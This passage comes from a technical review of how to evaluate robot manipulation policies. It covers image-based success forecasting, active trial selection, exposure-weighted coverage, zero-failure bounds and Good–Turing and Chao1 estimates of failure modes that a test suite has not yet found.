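Rebuilding every scene takes a lot of work. Majumdar and colleagues instead tried forecasting success from edited camera images, but their forecasts were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one of their two grasping policies and 19 for the other.

They measured each real success rate in 20 or more trials and suggest that an error of 19 points is roughly within the noise. That seems generous, because with 20 trials and a true rate of 50%, sampling alone would put the measured rate about 9 points off on average. The 19-point error is about twice what chance would explain, and the smaller error is about as low as the test could show.

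With photographs of the real conditions instead of edited images, the errors were 20 and 21 points. Unrealistic editing is therefore probably not the main source of error, though the edited images have faults, such as shadows that don't change with the light. There were only about 20 photographs per condition instead of 100, which made those predictions noisier.

Forecasting could greatly reduce the number of robot trials. A forecast for a new condition requires none, while checking twelve conditions for two policies took more than 500. The forecasts also helped Majumdar and colleagues decide where to collect training data. They recorded about an hour of demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the worst forecasts: blue light, a different table height and a blue table. After retraining, success rose to between two and seven times its earlier level in those conditions, and to between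 two and five times under other colours of light and table. They report no comparison with the same amount of data from other conditions, so some of the gain may have come simply from more varied data.

The forecasts cover only the failure rate. Having a person close to the table barely lowered success, so that condition would rank near the bottom of a list ordered by forecast failure rate, even though the arm may hit the person if it fails.

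### Choosing real trials by expected information

Other researchers keep the real trials but run fewer of them. The July 2026 study *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* tested π0 on a real arm in three tasks: picking up a block, setting a cup upright, and taking the lid off a pot to put a block inside. The researchers varied the object's position over an 11-by-11 grid and used three table heights and three camera positions. After excluding positions the arm couldn't reach, they ran every remaining combination, 2,331 trials in all, and scored each by how far the robot got through the task.

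With the full results in hand, they replayed the testing on a budget of 100 trials per task:

1. The method starts with 30 random conditions and their scores.
2. It fits a statistical model that predicts the score in every other condition, along with how uncertain each prediction is.
3. It selects the condition whose result should be most informative. One of the best rules looks for conditions where several versions of the model make confident but different predictions.
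4. It adds the recorded score for that condition and returns to step 2.

The comparison was a model fitted to randomly chosen conditions. The active method typically matched that model's lowest prediction error with 20 to 40 fewer trials. On a measure that also rewards realistic uncertainty, it saved 50 to 65. Each trial took about a minute, so saving 20 to 40 trials means 20 to 40 minutes of robot time per task. The saving would be worth more with slower trials or many policies. It is also a replayed saving, which assumes that repeating a trial would give the same score. The researchers had seen consistent behaviour in repeated trials, but a less predictable policy could reduce the benefit. (An earlier method, *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection* (2025), chooses among combinations of policy and task instead of conditions.)

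The study gives every condition equal weight, so an error at a camera position that nobody uses counts as much as one at the usual position. One of the selection rules reduces the average uncertainty over all conditions, and a tester could easily weight that average by exposure and severity. The researchers decided against a rule that favours conditions with large losses because it would have concentrated the trials in a few places, and they wanted an accurate picture everywhere. A tester concerned about injuries might prefer that concentration.

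They also found that fixing the worst failures helped less than fixing milder ones. In the cup task, scored from 0 to 3, the robot averaged 0.50 in conditions where they had seen it fail. Adding demonstrations in those conditions raised the average over all the conditions they tested by 0.61. The robot averaged only 0.23 in the conditions that the model predicted to be worst, and adding demonstrations there raised the overall average by 0.45. A developer who ranks failure modes by risk may therefore also want to consider which repair would most improve performance in other conditions.

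### Rare situations

One objection to weighting by known frequency is that it plays down the rare situations people generate test suites to cover, since developers already meet the common ones in everyday use. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes a library of driving scenarios that deliberately has no such weights. Waymo uses the library to check that the car can handle the kinds of conflict it might reasonably encounter, and doesn't try to estimate an overall crash rate from it.

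The objection is right about coverage. Take the profile used for suite A, with dim light in 5% of tasks and a shifted camera in 2.5%, and compare three suites:

| Suite | Unweighted coverage | Weighted by exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Suite A, 16 cells | 5.6% | 51% |
| Every cell except those in suite A | 94.4% | 49% |
| Every cell except dim light with a shifted camera | 88.9% | 99.9% |

The weighted figure for the last suite doesn't reveal the fault used as the running example, a policy that fails whenever the light is dim and the camera is shifted. The unweighted figure for the second suite doesn't show that the suite leaves out half of everyday use. Reporting both figures exposes both gaps and requires only one extra column. Testers can do the same for failure modes by reporting the plain count, the total risk and the list of modes whose exposure is unknown.

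Weighting by exposure doesn't always favour common situations, either. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) gives a formula that also takes account of how much testing each situation has had. If situation i makes up a share pᵢ of use and the software has passed all tᵢ of its tests there, then

estimated chance of failure = sum over situations of pᵢ / (2 + tᵢ)

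Suppose normal light makes up 90% of use and the policy has passed 98 tests in it, while nobody has tested the other 10%. Normal light contributes 0.9/100 = 0.009, and the untested 10% contributes 0.1/2 = 0.05. By this formula, the next test should therefore go to the rarer conditions, even before anyone considers severity.

A situation that is rare for one robot can be common across a manufacturer's fleet. Dim light combined with a shifted camera occurs in 0.125% of tasks under this profile, so a fleet that does 10,000 tasks a day would encounter it about a dozen times daily.

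## Estimating the failure modes a suite has not found

A test suite may never trigger a failure that a fleet of robots would encounter a dozen times a day. Test results still put an upper bound on how common such unseen failures can be, and the number of failure modes that appeared only once gives some idea of how many modes the suite has missed.

### Passing every test

Suppose a policy fails in a share p of the scenes that a generator produces. If the tester draws n of these scenes independently, the chance that the policy passes them all is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of 0.1% or more with 99% confidence, this chance must be at most 1% when p = 0.001:

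0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.01, so n ≥ ln 0.01 / ln 0.999 ≈ 4,602.9

A policy that fails at least 0.1% of tests would pass 4,603 in a row at most 1% of the time. Jiang and colleagues used this calculation to set the length of each run on their surgical robot. The robot failed about 3% of random tests, so the bound, which requires a run with no failures, didn't apply.

For small failure rates, the upper bound on the failure rate after n passes and no failures is about 4.6/n at 99% confidence and 3/n at 95%. For example, 200 passes rule out only failure rates above about 1.5% at 95% confidence.

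Current VLAs fail too often to pass 4,603 tests in a row, but a tester can apply the bound to one serious kind of failure, such as hitting a person's hand, and ignore others, such as dropping a can. At one minute per trial, 4,603 trials on a real arm would take about 77 hours.

The tester has to fix the number of tests in advance. Someone who restarts the count after every failure and stops at 4,603 passes in a row will eventually reach that number with any policy that sometimes passes. Repeated rollouts in the same scene aren't independent, so four rollouts in each of 1,151 scenes give only 1,151 independent draws.

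### Modes seen only once

Once failures have appeared, the Good–Turing estimate gives the chance that the next test will show a new mode. Alan Turing developed the idea while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War. Imagine removing one test from the suite and checking whether its failure mode appears in any of the others. It is missing from the others only if it occurs exactly once in the whole suite. The share of tests for which this happens estimates how often a further test would show something new:

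chance of a new mode ≈ f₁ / n

where f₁ is the number of modes seen exactly once and n is the number of tests. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied this to software testing by borrowing from ecology, where it estimates the chance that the next animal caught belongs to an unseen species. A test takes the place of the animal, and a class of program behaviour takes the place of the species.

Ecologists also estimate the total number of species. A common formula is Chao1:

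estimated total = S + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁² / (2f₂)

where S is the number of modes seen so far and f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. If f₂ is zero, f₁(f₁ − 1)/2 replaces the last fraction. Chao1 is a lower bound, which is close to the true total only if the unseen modes are about as common as those seen once.

In 18,412 random tests of the surgical robot, six failure patterns appeared 609, 5, 3, 2, 4 and 1 times. Because only one pattern appeared exactly once, the estimated chance that the next test reveals a new pattern is 1/18,412. One pattern also appeared exactly twice, which gives an estimated total of 6 + 1/2 = 6.5 patterns, including any not yet found.

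Both figures are fragile because they depend on so few tests. If the rarest pattern had appeared a second time, the estimated chance would have been zero and the total 6. A general guarantee, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates from earlier work by McAllester and Ortiz, holds with confidence 1 − γ for any distribution:

error ≤ 1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / n)

For 18,412 tests and 95% confidence, this is 3.7 percentage points, almost 700 times the estimate. A rougher calculation is more useful. If the true chance were 1 in 4,000, a suite of this size would contain an average of about 4.6 patterns seen only once, but about 6% of the time it would contain one or none. A true chance several times higher than the estimate is therefore quite possible.

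### The seventh pattern

A genetic search of the same size then found a seventh pattern, once. The table applies both formulas to three of the suites that Jiang and colleagues ran, each with 18,412 tests:

| Suite | Patterns seen | Seen once | Seen twice | Estimated chance of a new one | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, task coordinates | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 in 18,412 | 6.5 |
| Random, position in space | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
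| Genetic search | 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 in 18,412 | 7 |

The seventh pattern doesn't contradict the estimates in the first row. A chance of 1 in 18,412 per test is small, but it adds up over a whole suite. Böhme gives a formula for the number of new classes to expect in m further tests:

expected new modes = f₀ × [1 − (1 − f₁/(n × f₀ + f₁))ᵐ]

where f₀ is the estimated number of unseen modes, here 0.5. Another 18,412 random tests would be expected to find 0.43 new patterns. If the seventh pattern really had a chance of 1 in 18,412, the first random suite would have missed it 37% of the time.

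The genetic search also drew from a different distribution than the random suite. One pattern appeared 5 times in the random suite and 392 times in the search. An estimate from random tests gives the chance that the next random test will show a new pattern, so it can't predict what such a search will find.

In the second row, both formulas suggest that nothing is missing, although random tests in task coordinates found five other patterns. Böhme stresses that such estimates apply only to inputs the generator can produce, and compares this to a net that can't catch species smaller than its mesh.

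### Estimates under different rules for modes

The tester also has to fix the rule for what counts as one mode. The ten failed grasps that produced different totals under different rules also produce very different estimates. Here n is 10, so the chance refers to the next failure instead of the next test:

| Rule | Modes seen | Seen once | Seen twice | Estimated chance of a new one | Estimated total |
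|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 3 |
| Cause | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0% | 4 |
| Zone and light | 6 | 3 | 2 | 30% | 8.0 |
| Zone, light and object | 10 | 10 | 0 | 100% | 50.5 |

The last total is higher than the 4 × 3 × 4 = 48 possible combinations. The formulas rely on modes that recur, and few do when almost every failure is its own mode.

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, found the same effect in real data. They measured the share of a system's use that falls into states with too few examples, using recordings from motion sensors that people wore. Describing each recording by activity alone gave 14 states. Adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement gave 78, and the under-sampled share rose although the recordings were the same. With an even finer description, about 95% of use fell into states with fewer than five examples. (Despite the paper's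 framing, these results use the observed shares, which give unseen states a weight of zero, instead of Good–Turing estimates.)

Exact matching fails for continuous scenes because no two failures have the can in exactly the same place. *Good–Turing for neighborhoods* (Yi, 2026) counts near matches instead. The tester defines a neighbourhood around each value, such as all positions within two centimetres, and estimates the chance that the next draw will land near a value seen exactly k times. Yi proves that the worst-case error grows no faster with overlapping neighbourhoods than with exact matching. The guarantee is still loose, since it limits the typical error only to about 5 percentage points for k = 1 and 10,000 draws. It also requires that the draws are independent and that the tester chooses the neighbourhoods before seeing the data.

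### Generators that react to earlier results

Many generators don't draw tests independently from a fixed distribution. Quality-diversity search, Karnik and colleagues' instruction search, and RoboGene use earlier results to decide what to generate next.

The estimate can be too high or too low. Suppose a policy has ten failure modes, and the generator avoids repeating any of them. After ten failures, it has found each mode once, so the estimated chance of finding a new mode is 100% when the true chance is zero. A search that keeps returning to known faults soon finds each of them several times, which brings the estimate close to zero however many modes remain unfound.

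Böhme tested the estimates on AFL, a program that generates inputs at random and keeps those that reach new code as starting points for further changes. These are the results from a week of testing an image library, where each class is a path through the code:

| Time | Inputs | Paths found | Seen once | Seen twice | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 4,944 | 447 | 70 | about 6,370 |
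| 24 hours | 124.8 million | about 5,090 | 95 | 42 | about 5,200 |
| 7 days | 973 million | 5,392 | – | – | 5,408 |

After 12 hours, the supposed lower bound was nearly a thousand paths above the final estimate. After 24 hours, it was below the number that AFL went on to find. Böhme considered the estimates reasonably accurate overall, and they improved with time. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) was much more critical. It found that the usual estimators substantially understate the remaining risk for tools like AFL, and that a tester who relies on them might need to continue for orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk.

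### Proposed corrections

*Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, 2024) predicts how fast a test run will discover new code. The method shuffles the order of the tests within short stretches of the run, during which the distribution of tests changes little. Each shuffled stretch resembles a sample from a fixed distribution, so the method can estimate its discovery rate. These estimates form a roughly straight line when plotted against time on logarithmic axes, and extending the line predicts later rates. For four of five programs, the error in the predicted rate was at least ten times smaller than with a standard method from ecology.

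Another correction deals with tests that reveal several new things at once. In a single rollout, a robot might miss the can, knock over a cup and then drop the can. Dividing the number of modes seen once by the number of tests can then give a "probability" above 1. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, instead count the tests that contain at least one such mode:

chance of a new mode ≈ (tests containing a mode that no other test contains) / n

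In one example, the hundredth run of a program enters a long stretch of unvisited code, leaving 1,021 code elements that only one run has reached. The ordinary estimate jumps to 10.21, while the corrected one is 0.03. In one experiment with random inputs, the chance of reaching new code fell below 1 in 1,000 after about 6 minutes, when a tester using that threshold could have stopped. The corrected estimate reached that level after 7 minutes and the ordinary one after 356.

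The corrections are much less reliable for search that adapts. Across eight programs, Lee and Böhme found that the existing reset estimator was always too low by a factor of more than 100. Another method, which averages separate estimates for each starting input, was too high by a factor of about 70 on average, or 33 with their correction. Robot testers would probably do no better, because they have thousands of rollouts at most, whereas software tools can run thousands of tests a second.

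The correction for several modes per test would, however, suit a language model that writes twenty scenes in one answer. Those scenes aren't independent, since the model may write each one to differ from the others. If the tester sends the same prompt each time and includes no earlier results, separate answers are independent. Each answer then counts as one draw, and the formula estimates the chance that the next answer will contain a new mode.

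A tester can also avoid the problem by separating search from estimation. The search produces a list of known modes, and the tester then runs a separate random suite to look for modes not on the list. If 4,603 independent tests reveal none, then by the zero-failure bound, the chance of a new mode per test is below 0.1% with 99% confidence. The search can use any method, as long as the list is final before the random tests begin.

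For the surgical robot, the genetic search found all seven patterns, and none of the 18,412 random tests in task coordinates showed an eighth. If we treat the seven as a list fixed in advance, the chance that such a test shows an eighth pattern is below about 1 in 4,000, with 99% confidence.

### Flat discovery curves

Testers often stop testing when they no longer find new failure modes. A discovery curve plots the number of modes found against the number of tests, and its expected slope is the chance that the next test will reveal a new one.

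The time since the last discovery is a poor guide to that slope. Twelve hours into Böhme's test of the image library, AFL had found nothing new for 18 minutes, but the Good–Turing estimate implied an average wait of only a minute and a half for the next discovery. After 24 hours, AFL had found something new just 31 seconds earlier, but the estimated wait was 15 minutes.

A flat stretch can also end suddenly if the generator adapts. In the same case study, AFL had run 70.5% of the program's statements after ten minutes. Extrapolation predicted 71.7% after fifteen minutes, but the actual figure was 83.3%. The prediction was well within the limit ecologists recommend for extrapolation, which is twice the sample size.

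A more specific proposal is to keep testing until the number of modes seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice. From then on, the number of unseen modes should be no larger than the number seen once. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, explain that the published theorem applies only when all modes are equally common. They plan to test the rule on real programs and on artificial ones whose reachable code is known, but report no results yet. The surgical robot's random suite meets the condition, with one pattern seen once and one seen twice, and the search found one more pattern. This agrees with the rule, but with counts this small, the agreement could easily be luck.

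With a fixed generator, a long flat stretch is good evidence that new modes are rare in the scenes the generator produces, but many such modes may remain. Suppose a policy has three common failure modes and a hundred rare ones, each with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in a given test. A suite of 1,000 tests would find the common ones many times and would have about a 90% chance of finding none of the rare ones. In that case, the curve would be flat and Chao1 would estimate a total of three. The curve also flattens once the suite has found every mode the rule allows, as with an oracle that can report only three kinds of failure.

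A flat curve also doesn't show that the missing modes are harmless. The home robot hits a person's hand only 0.2 times per 1,000 tasks, but this failure accounts for a fifth of the total risk in suite F. If the generator sampled scenes as often as they occur in use, 1,000 rollouts would have an 82% chance of missing it. Pal and colleagues define a version of their measure that weights each state by its risk, but no one can assign a severity to a failure they haven't thought of.
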